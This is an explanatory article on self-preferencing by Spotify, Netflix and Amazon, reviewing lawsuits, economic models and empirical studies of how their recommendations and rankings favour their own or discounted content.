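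Discovery Mode changes Spotify's incentive by giving it a direct saving when it recommends songs whose suppliers have agreed to the discount. A revenue pool alone gives it no such saving from preferring one label's songs to another's. Lopatto reports that an internal chart cited by Pelly puts Discovery Mode's gross profit at €61.4 million between May 2022 and May 2023. If all of it came from the 30% commission, the promoted streams would have earned about €205 million in royalties at full rates. Spotify hoped for much more growth, and an internal document envisaged the tool influencing 30–50% of all recommendations from 2025 onwards. Whether it reached that share isn't public, but by August 2025 it had become a critical part of many marketing strategies, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Chorus.fm's *How Spotify’s Tool Went From ‘Payola’ Accusations to Widespread Use*. People in the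 industry told Bloomberg that the tool would not create new fans by itself.

Spotify gives listeners a general notice that commercial considerations may influence recommendations, and a spokesperson described Discovery Mode as "clearly disclosed in the app and on our website", according to The Music Network, an Australian trade publication. Lopatto writes that listeners aren't told about the extra promotion. Both can be right if Spotify discloses the system but doesn't label the individual songs it promotes. Personalised playlists do carry a line that names the listener and says Spotify made the playlist for them.

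### The lawsuit over "modern payola"

Payola is secretly paying radio stations to play a record. US law forbids it on broadcast radio and television, but Spotify is not a broadcaster. On 4 November 2025 Genevieve Capolongo, a subscriber, sued Spotify in a federal court in New York, alleging that it deceives its customers. In her complaint, *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025), she called Discovery Mode and Spotify's supposedly organic playlists a modern form of payola. She sought to represent other subscribers too, and asked the court to make Spotify disclose when payment or other commercial interests affect a recommendation.

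Spotify called the allegations "nonsense". According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify calls ‘payola’ lawsuit ‘nonsense’ as class action targets playlist practices*, the company said that Discovery Mode doesn't operate in Discover Weekly or the AI DJ, two features Capolongo had named, and that many independent musicians use it. Capolongo's own evidence does not fit Discovery Mode well. She said she preferred music outside the mainstream but kept hearing Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber, whereas Pelly found that independent and do-it-yourself artists were the most likely to opt in. An ordinary recommender that relies on popularity could have produced the same feed without any payments.

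No court has decided who is right. On 30 April 2026 Judge John Koeltl sent the dispute to private arbitration because Capolongo had accepted terms of use that required it. He dismissed the class claims with prejudice, so she can't bring them again, and stayed the rest of the case until the arbitration ends, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit*. She had put her own loss at about $5 to $21, too little to cover the cost of an individual case. Spotify won on procedure, and the judge did not find Discovery Mode lawful, according to The IP Press' *Capolongo v. Spotify and Platform-Controlled Dispute Design*. Courts in the European Union would probably examine such an arbitration clause more closely.

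Pressure continues by other routes. On 22 April 2026 the attorney general of Texas demanded information from Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music in an investigation of alleged payola. Benesch, a US law firm, notes that the authorities may not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone or that customers relied on what it told them. Another firm gathered Spotify users with similar claims and has since closed its list, as Labaton Keller Sucharow's *Did Spotify Mislead You About Personalized Music Recommendations?* (2026) shows. (A rapper's lawsuit from the same week as Capolongo's concerned fake streams, not Discovery Mode. A court has dismissed it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins dismissal of lawsuit*.)

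### Who gains from the discount

*Dance to My Tune!* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2025) models Discovery Mode with one streaming service and two labels. The smaller label charges less, and could also represent a supplier of ghost artists. Listeners can choose songs themselves, which takes effort, or let the service choose. The service can't influence the songs they choose themselves. The further its selection departs from a listener's ideal mix, the more of the songs that listener chooses.

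Suppose a listener's ideal mix is 40% from the small label and 60% from the major. A label would receive its full royalty rate if the listener played nothing else, and the small label's rate is 10. Shifting the mix by ten percentage points costs the listener 0.10, and choosing every song by hand costs 0.60 in effort. The discount is 30%. Solving the paper's equations with these numbers gives the small label's income per listener:

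| Major label's royalty rate | No Discovery Mode | Both labels join | Only the major joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 4.00 | 6.04 | 1.33 |
| 11.5 | 6.25 | 6.07 | 1.36 |

In the first row, the difference between the two rates is too small to make steering worthwhile for the service, so the small label starts with its natural 40% share. With Discovery Mode, the service raises the label's share of background listening to 90%, and listeners respond by choosing about 42% of their music themselves. The small label gains 2.04, the service gains 0.63, and the major label loses 3.06.

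In the second row, Discovery Mode leaves the small label worse off. The major is expensive enough that the service was already steering listeners towards the small label without charging for it. Under Discovery Mode, the small label has to accept a discounted royalty for this treatment, and its income falls from 6.25 to 6.07. It signs anyway, because if it refused, the major would accept the discount, the service would steer listeners towards the major, and the small label would earn only 1.36.

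The service is never worse off in this model, and listeners always get a mix further from their ideal. Gambato and Sandrini therefore count listeners as worse off. But in the equations, the service has to cut its fee to keep them, and the cut (0.40 in the first row) exactly offsets their loss. A real subscriber who values the service far above its fee would stay without a cut and be worse off.

The model makes Discovery Mode look better than it should, because it applies the discount only to the extra plays that steering brings, while Spotify takes its commission on all plays of a promoted song in the listed contexts. If the 30% applied to all the small label's background plays and nothing else changed, the label's income would be about 5.3 in the first row, which is still a gain, and about 5.4 in the second, which is now a substantial loss. Which row describes Spotify depends on whether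 it was already steering listeners away from the major labels before 2020, and there is some evidence on that.

### What a place on a playlist is worth

Steering matters only if recommendations change what people hear. Popular songs tend to get onto popular playlists, so comparing songs on and off a list wouldn't separate the list's effect from the songs' appeal. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2021), in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, used four methods to separate the two. One measures how a song's streams change around the days it joins and leaves a playlist.

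Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that a place on Today's Top Hits, which then had about 18.5 million followers, brings a song almost 20 million extra streams, or roughly one per follower. The rights holders earn $116,000 to $163,000 from those streams, or about 0.6 to 0.8 cents each. They also found that a place on New Music Friday, Spotify's weekly selection of new releases, makes a song considerably more likely to succeed, even if the artist is new.

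These figures help to explain why labels accept Discovery Mode. A label that could get the same boost for 30% of the extra royalties would still keep at least $81,000, though Spotify doesn't sell places on Today's Top Hits this way. The figures also give a rough idea of how much money was involved in Perfect Fit Content. At ordinary rates, Ekfat's 4 million streams would have earned around $24,000 to $33,000. Spotify presumably paid less than that, and a musician on a flat fee of a few hundred dollars would have received almost none of it.

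Not all of the money is a loss to other artists, since some listeners might otherwise have played nothing. But an official playlist has a limited number of places, and when editors filled more than 100 playlists with commissioned music, working musicians in those genres lost one of their main routes to an audience. Someone at an independent ambient and electronic label told Pelly that these anonymous producers were getting favourable treatment that had more often gone to actual independent artists.

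### Was the ranking biased?

A playlist may have many songs from one kind of label because those songs are better, so their number alone doesn't show bias. *Playlisting Favorites* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel, 2021) tests for bias without requiring anyone to judge the music. Spotify's editors rank the songs on New Music Friday, and the test treats each rank as a forecast of how well the song will do. If one group's songs do better than others with the same rank, the editors ranked that group too low, so the ranking was biased against it.

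Suppose that, among songs ranked tenth, 30% of those from major labels later become hits but only 20% of those from independents do. The list gave these songs about the same help because they had the same rank, so editors who treated both groups alike would have put the major-label songs higher. These figures are invented, but researchers found a bias in the same direction in data from 2017, when New Music Friday favoured independent labels. It also seemed to favour women, though the evidence for that was weaker.

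The result was surprising because people in the industry had mostly worried about favouritism towards the major labels. A conspicuous case of the opposite came the next summer, when Drake released *Scorpion* (2018) and his songs appeared across Spotify's playlists, including one for the best of British music, although he is Canadian. Gambato and Sandrini cite the episode as a sign that paid or arranged promotion may more often go to stars. The two findings don't contradict each other, since the episode concerned one album and the test covers a year of new releases.

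A weakness of the test is that promotion outside the playlist also affects how well songs do. Major labels have more money for radio campaigns and advertising, so if two equally appealing songs shared a rank, the major-label one would still do better afterwards. An editor who ranked songs purely by how much listeners would enjoy them would then appear biased towards independents. The finding therefore shows a departure from ranking by commercial success, but it doesn't show that listeners got worse music. They may well have got more interesting music.

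### Cost, bargaining or taste

Lower cost, the most obvious explanation, could account for the lean towards independent music only if the independents had agreed to lower rates, and their contracts are confidential. If all labels share the revenue pool on equal terms, Spotify saves nothing by favouring independents, and minimum payments to large labels give it a reason to favour those labels instead. If cost did explain the lean, Spotify would belong in the second row of the table, because it would have been steering towards the smaller label before any discount existed.

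In theory, bargaining is a better reason for Spotify to lean toward independent music. According to Pelly, three companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, control about 70% of the recorded music market. Spotify promises almost any song a listener can think of, so losing any one of them would seriously weaken its service, and they know it. Each listener who comes to like independent music makes such a loss slightly less harmful, so the lean could strengthen Spotify's outside option in the way Drugov and Jeon describe.

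Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen (2024) study this contest between Spotify and the major labels in *Platform Power Struggle*. Gambato and Sandrini read the paper as showing that streaming services are generally biased against the majors, and were so before Discovery Mode. A general bias is harder to attribute to the preferences of the few people who compile New Music Friday. The 2024 paper also suggests that a biased playlist would drive away few customers, because listeners can skip a song they dislike without leaving the service.

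The major labels can respond to steering by buying independents. In Gambato and Sandrini's model, a bigger major-label catalogue makes listeners more sensitive to steering, so the service does less of it. With the numbers from the first row, a 10% rise in that sensitivity cuts the shift in background listening from 50 percentage points to 44. Sony bought two independent distributors in 2017, Finetunes in Germany and Phonofile in Norway, and later AWAL in Britain. Charles Caldas, who ran Merlin, the coalition of independent labels, complained that majors were collecting independent rights to strengthen their bargaining position with digital services. Acquisitions also bring ordinary royalties, so they would make sense even without steering.

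The remaining explanation is the editors' taste. They may like independent labels, or may think a discovery playlist is wasted on songs that people will hear on the radio anyway. The apparent lean towards women also suggests taste, because a singer's sex has no obvious effect on her royalty rate or on Spotify's next contract with Universal. At least part of what the test detects therefore probably comes from what the editors valued.

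The explanations make different predictions. If Spotify was bargaining, the lean should grow as a contract comes up for renewal and shrink once the labels have signed. If it was saving money, the lean should follow differences in royalty rates between labels. If the lean came from taste, it should show neither pattern, though it might change when Spotify changed its editors. An outsider with good playlist data could look for the first and third patterns, but would need the contracts to check the second.

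## Netflix: promotion of its own series and films

Netflix licenses outside titles for fixed fees, as Drugov and Jeon note, so it saves no royalty when a subscriber picks one of its own titles instead. But when a licence runs out, Netflix has to pay again or lose the title, whereas it keeps its own titles, which it calls Originals.

### Licences that expire

Leung, Qi and Strumpf (2025), in *Dissecting Netflix's Self-Preferencing*, found that subscribers became significantly more likely to cancel when a licensed series left Netflix's US catalogue. The loss of a film had a small and even slightly negative effect on cancellations.

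The owner of a popular series can therefore ask for a high price at renewal. Suppose Netflix would lose 200,000 subscribers, each worth $100, if it lost the series. The series is worth $20 million to Netflix, and if the two sides split that evenly, the licence costs $10 million. If Netflix's own series had meanwhile given half of those subscribers enough reason to stay, the licence would cost only $5 million. Recommending an Original today can thus lower licence fees later, which is the outside-option effect in Drugov and Jeon's two-period model.

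According to *Where its Originals strategy is paying off for Netflix*, a report by the data vendor Plum Research, Netflix also has to keep producing new hits because it has no archive to fall back on, unlike the older American studios. Paramount, for instance, has 30,000 television episodes.

### Originals in the Top 10

The most visible place to look for favouritism is the Top 10, a row on the Netflix homepage of the most popular titles in the user's country. According to Netflix's *Now*, the post that announced the row, the list changes daily and its titles carry a special badge. The row sits higher or lower on the page depending on how relevant its titles are to the user.

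Originals made up 70% of the titles on Netflix's daily Top 10 lists in the first month, according to TheWrap's *70% of Netflix’s Top 10 Titles Over First Month of Daily Lists* (2020). That doesn't show favouritism, because Originals may have been more popular. To measure popularity independently of Netflix, Leung and his co-authors used Wikipedia page views for each title. They combined these with a weekly record of Netflix's US catalogue from 2016 to 2025, the official Top 10 rankings since 2021, and viewing data from tens of millions of American smart TVs.

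Originals were substantially more likely to reach the Top 10 than licensed titles that were available at the same time and equally popular by this measure. The advantage of being an Original was about as large as the effect of popularity, especially for series.

Leung and colleagues used difference-in-differences to estimate how a place in the Top 10 affects viewing. Suppose two similar series each have 100 viewers a day, and one enters the Top 10. A week later it has 130 viewers a day, while the other has 90. The estimated effect of the list is 40 viewers a day, because the first series gained 30 and would probably have lost 10 otherwise. With real titles, they found that a Top 10 place significantly increased later viewing, and more so for Originals.

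The method can overstate the effect, because titles usually enter the Top 10 when their audience is already growing. If people were recommending the first series to their friends, it might have reached 120 viewers without the list. Matching helps only if the comparison series had an audience that was growing equally fast.

Leung, Qi and Strumpf (2026) revised the paper under the same title. Both versions report that Originals are more likely to reach the Top 10 and that being on the list increases viewing. The new version compares titles around the date each first entered the list, and adds that the effect on viewing is weaker on devices already used to watch a lot of Netflix. The authors attribute this to frequent viewers relying on personal recommendations instead. Frequent viewers may also have watched a popular title before it reached the list.

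The abstract of the 2026 version no longer mentions cancellations, a larger effect for Originals, or the comparison with the effect of popularity. The 2025 abstract concluded that Netflix steers attention towards its own content, while the 2026 abstract refers instead to evidence of "platform gatekeeping". The findings that appear in both versions are safer to rely on.

### Promotion or demand?

Netflix's help page *Top 10 lists aren't showing* describes the Top 10 list as the most watched titles in the user's country. If that is accurate, Originals get onto the list because people watch them, but this doesn't explain why they are watched more than their Wikipedia traffic would predict. Promotion elsewhere on the homepage is one possible reason among others.

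People can often watch a licensed series somewhere other than Netflix. Suppose an Original and a licensed series each have 2 million viewers in total and the same number of Wikipedia page views. Everyone watches the Original on Netflix, but only 40% watch the licensed series there, and the rest use other services or already own it. Netflix then records 2 million viewers for the Original and 800,000 for the licensed series. A list that accurately ranked titles by Netflix viewers would put the Original higher, and a researcher who used Wikipedia page views to measure popularity could mistake that higher rank for self-preferencing.

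Many people watch a new season of an Original in the weeks after its release, while an older licensed series may gain its viewers slowly over the year. A daily list would then also favour the Original, even if both had the same annual audience. Heavily watched licensed titles do appear on the list. *The Office* was on the television list almost every day in the first month, and *All American*, from the American network The CW, reached first place.

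Even if Netflix applies its ranking rule faithfully, a list based on viewing can still reflect the company's own promotion. Netflix counts all viewing towards a title's popularity, whether or not people finish it. If a million people try a film because it was promoted on the homepage, and most of them give up halfway, the film still rises in the ranking. It may then get a badge and a place in the Top 10 row, which bring in more viewers.

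*Should You Trust the Netflix Top 10?*, an article in the newsletter Stat Significant, compares the ratings of films that made the Top 10 with those of Netflix films that never did. It finds that the average Top 10 film is rated about 0.5% lower and concludes that Netflix pushes its Originals into the ranking. But the gap is tiny, and the films that never made the list may include classics that Netflix licensed because they were already well regarded.

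A better test, like the one researchers applied to Spotify's playlists, would check whether Originals did worse than licensed titles that Netflix showed equally prominently to similar users. Only Netflix has the data on what it showed to whom, and outsiders will soon get less information about viewing as well. Netflix's engagement report now covers six months at a time, but from 2027 it will be published only once a year, according to Morningstar's *Netflix Earnings* (2026).

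### How much the recommender can change

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) studies how strongly Netflix's recommendations affect viewing. It uses Netflix's internal viewing records for about 2 million American users over 35 days in early 2025, when they could choose from roughly 7,000 titles. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it. The sixth, Guy Aridor, whose model of platforms that produce content appeared earlier, was a paid contractor.

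In their model, a user either picks one title on a given day or watches nothing. Each title has a score v, which combines how well it fits the user's viewing history with a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The bonus depends on the title and on its position on the page. The chance that the user picks title j is

exp(v_j) / (1 + the sum of exp(v) over all titles)

where the 1 stands for watching nothing. Suppose exp(v) is 0.01 for one title and adds up to 0.99 for all the others. The chance of picking that title is 0.01 / 2, or 0.5%. A bonus of 1.1 multiplies its 0.01 by three, and the chance rises to almost 1.5%.

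The bonus from being recommended is hard to separate from taste, because Netflix recommends titles to the people most likely to want them. However, Netflix also varies its recommendations slightly at random to learn. Zielnicki and his co-authors account for what the recommender knew about each user and title, then treat the remaining variation as if it were random.

The researchers checked the model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix showed one category of titles, such as films or unscripted shows, more often and others less often. They measured where the lost viewing went. For example, if the titles shown less often lost 100 viewings and another title gained 12, the diversion to that title was 12%. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results.

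The researchers then used the model to simulate simpler recommenders. Engagement here means the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squares of all titles' shares of viewing, so it rises when a few titles take most of the audience.

| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
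| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

About ten years earlier, Netflix relied on matrix factorisation, which predicts a user's taste from patterns in who watched what. If 50 out of 100 users currently watch something each day, returning to this method would reduce the number to 48, and random recommendations would reduce it to 42. The researchers didn't tune their matrix factorisation model, so a well-tuned one might do better. But they think the real losses would probably be larger than estimated, because users would come to trust a worse recommender less.

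These losses look small next to the often repeated figure that recommendations drive about 80% of Netflix viewing. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) also uses that figure, citing a 2015 paper. The two results are compatible, since people who get poor recommendations can search for something or settle for another title. The recommender therefore seems to influence which title people watch more than whether they watch at all, and a platform needs influence over that choice to steer viewers.

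The harm from a biased recommendation would depend on which users Netflix shows it to. Zielnicki and colleagues find that recommending a typical title to an average user roughly triples the chance that the user will watch it. They also compare average users who don't get the recommendation with the users Netflix chooses for it. About 51% of the difference in viewing arises because the chosen users were already more interested in the title. Another 7% is the effect a recommendation has on any user, and 42% arises because the chosen users respond to it more strongly.

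Suppose 1 in 1,000 average users would watch a title on a given day without a recommendation. About 3 in 1,000 would watch it with one. Among the users whom Netflix chooses, these percentages imply that about 16 in 1,000 would watch it anyway and 30 would after a recommendation. The recommendation therefore adds about 14 viewers per 1,000 users Netflix chooses, compared with about 2 per 1,000 average users.

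If Netflix used the same space to show an Original to people it didn't suit, it would therefore lose about 14 viewers and gain 2. That would soon show up in its engagement figures, which Netflix has reason to care about because, by its internal estimates, even the 4% loss from returning to matrix factorisation would be expensive. But if the Original suited the same people almost as well and added 13 viewers, the net loss would be only 1 viewer per 1,000. Netflix could justify many switches like that if they lowered its licence fees, and outsiders probably wouldn't notice.

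Moderately popular titles gain the most from good targeting. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), hits such as *Emily in Paris* and *Stranger Things*, both Originals, don't need much extra promotion, while very obscure titles appeal to too few people. A bias against licensed titles would therefore probably do the most damage to moderately popular ones. Evidence from the Top 10 could miss such a bias entirely, because the list covers only the biggest successes.

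From February to April 2025, Netflix ran an experiment with more than 8.5 million subscribers, keeping some on an old version of its recommender while others received every improvement. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix during the project, report that the improvements increased total viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. This would be surprising if Netflix were mainly promoting its most famous Originals, but the result doesn't show who owned the titles that gained.

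Zielnicki and his co-authors compare films with series, and children's titles with others, but do not compare Originals with licensed titles. Their model can estimate how much viewing Netflix would lose if a title left, after allowing for what people would watch instead. These estimates would be useful before a licence renewal, and the authors keep them confidential. They also decline to say how much users benefit from the recommendations.

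### Generative AI

Netflix uses generative AI mainly to help make films and series. By July 2026, its creative partners had used it on about 300 titles that year, mostly in post-production. Fortune (2026) reports that without it, some productions would have had to scale back important scenes because of the cost. For one documentary, Netflix used it to make 17 minutes of material in half the usual time and at half the usual cost.

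Savings like this don't give Netflix a direct reason to recommend AI-assisted titles, because they reduce what it spends before release, and an extra viewing costs it nothing whether or not the title used AI. The savings may also be a small share of a production's budget. If the documentary ran for 90 minutes and every minute normally cost the same, halving the cost of 17 minutes would save about 9% of the budget.

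Cheaper production could still affect recommendations indirectly. If Netflix can make more Originals for the same money, it will more often have a close substitute for a licensed title, both when it recommends and when it negotiates a renewal.

Thurrott's *Netflix Revenues Grew 17 Percent in Third Quarter* reports that Netflix, which has long used machine learning for recommendations, said in October 2025 that it would also use generative AI outside production, to improve its members' experience. By July 2026 it was using generative AI in the app, GamesRadar+'s *Netflix admits to using GenAI* (2026) reports. It has also told advertisers that they can use the technology to personalise their ads from 2026, according to The Current, a trade publication.

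The application closest to recommendation is GenPage, a generative approach to building the Netflix homepage that Aridor and colleagues cite. Traditionally, one algorithm chooses and orders the rows on the page, and others order the titles within each row. A generative system could change which titles people see without creating any new ones. Whether it favoured Originals would depend on what Netflix trained it to maximise.

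## Amazon: house brands in search results

Researchers pay Amazon shoppers to install a browser extension that records their search results, and in one experiment the extension also changed those results. Outsiders can't see what Netflix shows each subscriber. Economists have therefore come closer on Amazon than on any media platform to measuring how first-party products affect users.

Amazon sells goods under house brands, such as Amazon Basics and Solimo, alongside other companies' products. Suppose another company's pack of batteries sells for $10 and Amazon takes a 15% commission, or $1.50. If Amazon's own pack sells for $8 and costs $5.50 to supply, Amazon earns $2.50 on it, $1 more than the commission. A shopper who buys Amazon's pack instead saves $2, and is worse off only if the batteries are worth over $2 less to them.

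### Do the house brands rank too high?

For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay recorded 3,019 searches by 184 regular Amazon shoppers in the US. About a fifth of the searches returned at least one house brand. In those searches, Amazon's products appeared in 33rd place on average and other products in 43rd. Position matters because in 72% of all searches the shopper never went past the first page of results.

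Amazon's products were also cheaper and had more reviews, which could justify a higher place. The researchers therefore compared products with similar prices, ratings, delivery times and relevance to the search, and Amazon's brands still ranked 3.8 places higher. Sponsored listings, which sellers pay for, gained 6.6 places, so the advantage of being an Amazon brand was almost 60% as large as that of advertising. In other versions of the comparison, it fell to about 30%. Well-known brands such as Duracell had no clear advantage, so shoppers' preference for familiar brands probably doesn't explain the result.

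*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (Jürgensmeier and Skiera, 2024) found almost no self-preferencing on Amazon's sites in Germany, France and the UK. It measured visibility, meaning how prominently a product appears in unpaid search results across the whole site.

The first comparison used products that both Amazon and other sellers stock. Amazon picks one seller as the default for each product, and its choice changes over time. If Amazon favoured itself, a product should become more visible when Amazon is the default seller. That happened in only one of eight samples, French bestsellers, where the advantage was 4.9%. In the second comparison, Amazon Basics products were 46% to 50% less visible than close substitutes from other companies' private labels.

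### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Suppose people search for batteries using 100 different terms. Amazon's pack appears for ten of them, always in third place, though its features would justify seventh. A rival's pack appears for 40, always in fifth place. A researcher who looks only at the searches where Amazon's pack appears will correctly find favouritism, while one who adds up appearances across the site will correctly find that the rival is far more visible.

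Jürgensmeier and Skiera also used anonymous searches and left out advertisements, while Farronato and her co-authors recorded what real customers saw. Personalisation could explain some of the gap, but the later experiment showed no sign that Amazon varied its rankings with shoppers' characteristics.

Neither team could observe everything that makes a product appealing. Farronato and colleagues point out that click and purchase rates, which they did not have, might justify the house brands' higher positions. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, simulated markets in which the platform knew something about each product's appeal that the researcher didn't. The platform's own products averaged 14th place under an unbiased ranking when they had enough hidden appeal. They also averaged 14th under a heavily biased ranking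 when they had no hidden advantage, so a researcher could not distinguish the two cases from the ranks and visible features alone.

Across all the simulations, a test that controlled for visible features reached the right conclusion 78% of the time, but only 13% of the time in markets with no bias. An outcome-based test, like the one that compared songs at the same rank on Spotify's New Music Friday, was right 98% of the time.

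Controlling for visible features can also hide favouritism. Farronato and her co-authors controlled for the number of reviews, and Jürgensmeier and Skiera controlled for sales ranks. Amazon could have improved both for its own products by promoting them earlier.

*The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* (2026) also treats outcomes as the right standard where researchers can estimate the causal effect of a ranking. This is difficult because platforms rarely publish how much of each product they sell. Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), who audited several Amazon practices, note that behaviour in digital markets is easy to observe and propose large-scale automated audits, but their observation holds for rankings and not for sales.

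### An experiment that hid Amazon's brands

Even a perfect test for bias would not show whether shoppers are worse off. For *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay recruited American adults through Facebook advertisements between June and October 2023. Participants had to shop on Amazon at least two or three times a month, mainly on a computer. A browser extension assigned them at random to three groups. The first group saw Amazon as usual. For the second, the extension removed Amazon's brands from search results and closed the gaps. For the third, it removed the same number of products at random, so that the researchers could separate the effect of losing Amazon's brands from that of having less choice.

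Each participant then chose six products from categories such as batteries, socks and paper towels, and 1,579 people completed the task. To make them choose carefully, the researchers bought one of the chosen products for a third of the participants, who also received whatever was left of $50. The extension stayed installed for another eight weeks while participants shopped as usual.

Hiding Amazon's brands cut their share of the products chosen from 9% to 2%. Participants could still reach some of them through past orders. The replacements were similar to the products the first group chose. Their average price was $20.58, compared with $21.16 in the first group, a difference that could be due to chance, and the average rating was 4.6 stars in both groups. Shoppers didn't search more or open more product pages, and other retailers' sites didn't receive a larger share of their visits during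 the eight weeks.

The clearest difference was in review counts, which averaged about 19,000 for products chosen when Amazon's brands were absent and 28,000 for those chosen when they were present. More reviews may mean that a product is better, but they may also reflect Amazon's past promotion of its own brands or more effort to collect reviews for them. The difference is therefore weak evidence that shoppers ended up with worse products without Amazon's brands.

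### What shoppers would lose

Farronato and her co-authors estimated the value of Amazon's brands by fitting a demand model, similar to the Netflix one, to participants' choices. In the model, a product's score depends on its price, rating, delivery, position in the results and whether Amazon owns the brand. Different kinds of shopper can value Amazon's brands differently. The model also predicts how other sellers would change their prices if Amazon's brands disappeared.

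| Change to the search results | Consumer surplus per search | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.23 | |
| Remove Amazon's brands | $3.06 | −5.4% |
| Remove them, with other prices fixed | $3.08 | −4.8% |
| Remove as many products at random | $3.14 | −3.0% |
| Move Amazon's brands down six places | $3.22 | −0.30% |
| Move them down five places | $3.22 | −0.26% |

In other versions of the paper, Farronato and colleagues put the loss from removing the brands at 5.5%. Only about a tenth of it comes from higher prices elsewhere. Removal made shoppers worse off in every category that had house brands, with the largest loss for batteries and the smallest for moisturisers.

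Surplus fell by 5% even though shoppers found very similar replacements. In the model, each product is another chance that someone will find an unusually good match, so removing any products lowers surplus. Removing products at random lowers it by 3.0%. The remaining 2.4 percentage points arise because some shoppers particularly like Amazon's brands.

The experiment did not measure this loss directly. In the final survey, people who had received a product were about equally satisfied whether or not they had been able to see Amazon's brands. But only 158 people answered that question, too few to detect a small loss. The dollar amounts also depend on the assumption that a 1% price rise cuts a typical product's sales by about 5%, which the researchers based on outside evidence about sellers' profits.

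The result fits what economists have long found in physical shops, where store brands make up almost 20% of products sold. Farronato and her co-authors review older studies, which found that these brands gave shoppers cheaper goods of similar quality without weakening competition. Amazon's brands made up only 2.5% of participants' past orders.

The usual reply is that Amazon has more power than a supermarket, because its customers are less likely to leave. Jürgensmeier and Skiera's survey supports this. Most consumers believed that Amazon favours its own products, yet most said they wouldn't shop there less if somebody proved it. The fear of losing customers would therefore do little to restrain self-preferencing.

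### Why demotion doesn't help

Moving Amazon's brands down the results is closer to what regulators have in mind than removing them. In the experiment's data, the brands ranked about six places higher than products with similar visible features, and about five places higher after the researchers also adjusted for hidden appeal, which they used a model to estimate from people's choices. Amazon thus seems to have favoured its brands, but moving them down by either amount makes shoppers worse off by about one cent per search.

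This happens because tastes differ. Suppose ten shoppers want batteries. Three want Amazon's pack. The other seven each want a different rival and rather dislike Amazon's pack, so its average appeal is unremarkable. If the pack drops six places, three shoppers each have to look six places further, or 18 places in all. Six rivals each move up one place, which saves their buyers six places in all. The demotion therefore adds more searching than it saves, even though ranking by average appeal would produce it.

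Farronato and her co-authors estimated that people with children and people who had bought an Amazon brand before valued Amazon's brands more than other people did. When asked what they would pay for an Amazon version of a $25 product, participants offered $1.75 less on average, but a sizeable minority would have paid extra.

The estimated loss is so small that demoting house brands probably makes almost no difference to shoppers in the short run, though it may matter a great deal to a rival that gains a few places.

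### What eight weeks cannot show

The model allows prices to change but holds everything else fixed. Over several years, a company that keeps losing its place to a house brand might stop improving its product or leave the market. A new company might never enter, because it needs early sales to collect reviews. Rivals could also respond by improving their products to beat the house brand. In Aridor and Goncalves's model, the outcome depends on how much a producer can earn elsewhere. A battery maker that also supplies supermarkets is in a much stronger position than a small brand that sells only on Amazon.

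Shoppers' habits may also take longer than eight weeks to change. The experiment covers household goods that people buy often and can easily compare, and its participants were frequent customers, whose tastes may differ from those of people who rarely use Amazon. (Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025. The authors had finished the research by then, and their universities funded it.)

### Amazon's own books

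Reimers and Waldfogel found a larger harm to users in a different part of Amazon. The Kindle Daily Deal page promotes about 50 discounted ebooks each day, some of them from Amazon's own publishing arm. Between April and July 2022, Amazon's titles appeared at position 17.5 on average and other titles at 26.5, although Amazon's sold less than half as many copies. At the same position, and after adjusting for price, Amazon's titles sold about 50% fewer copies. An outcome-based test would show this result if Amazon placed its own books too high.

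To estimate how much readers lost, they fitted a formula much like the earlier V + w × M to the rankings. It scores each book on its appeal to readers and its price, then adds a fixed bonus if Amazon published it. Without the bonus, Amazon's books would appear at position 41.1 on average, instead of 17.5. The actual rankings gave readers 3.3% less consumer surplus than rankings without the bonus, and brought in 5.3% less revenue from book sales.

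Reimers and Waldfogel call these results illustrative. They had to infer sales from Amazon's sales rankings, which may not separate purchases from loans through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's ebook subscription. Almost all of Amazon's own titles are in Kindle Unlimited, but only some of the others are, so the comparison could be uneven. The size of the bias also depends heavily on the method. On a list of 50 books, it is about 5 places when they control for visible features, 24 in the full model and 43 in the simple outcome test.

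The contrast with the shopping experiment is partly real, because the daily page shows everyone the same list and a reader who dislikes Amazon's titles has to scroll past them every time. But the book model also has no separate group of readers who particularly like Amazon's books. In the shopping experiment, demotion did harm because of such shoppers, so the 3.3% may be too high.

### Rankings under pressure from regulators

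In September 2023 the European Commission designated Amazon a gatekeeper under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits how large platforms may rank their own products. Later that month the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon. In *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny*, Waldfogel (2024) tracked Amazon's search rankings before and after these events. He ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of its national sites from June 2023 to March 2024 and collected more than 8 million results.

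Until October 2023, Amazon's brands ranked about 30 places higher than products with similar visible features. During that month the advantage shrank to about 20 places and stayed there. Other brands that appeared often, including Samsung and Logitech, kept their positions. The same change appeared in the EU, the US and elsewhere. About a quarter of the change came from the same products ranking lower, and the rest from changes in which Amazon products appeared among the first 150 or so results.

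Hidden appeal could explain a steady advantage of 30 places, but that appeal is unlikely to have dropped in one month for Amazon's brands alone. The timing is therefore strong evidence that Amazon changed how it treats them. Amazon had also withdrawn some house brands that year, but even the house-brand products it still sold became less likely to appear in the results.

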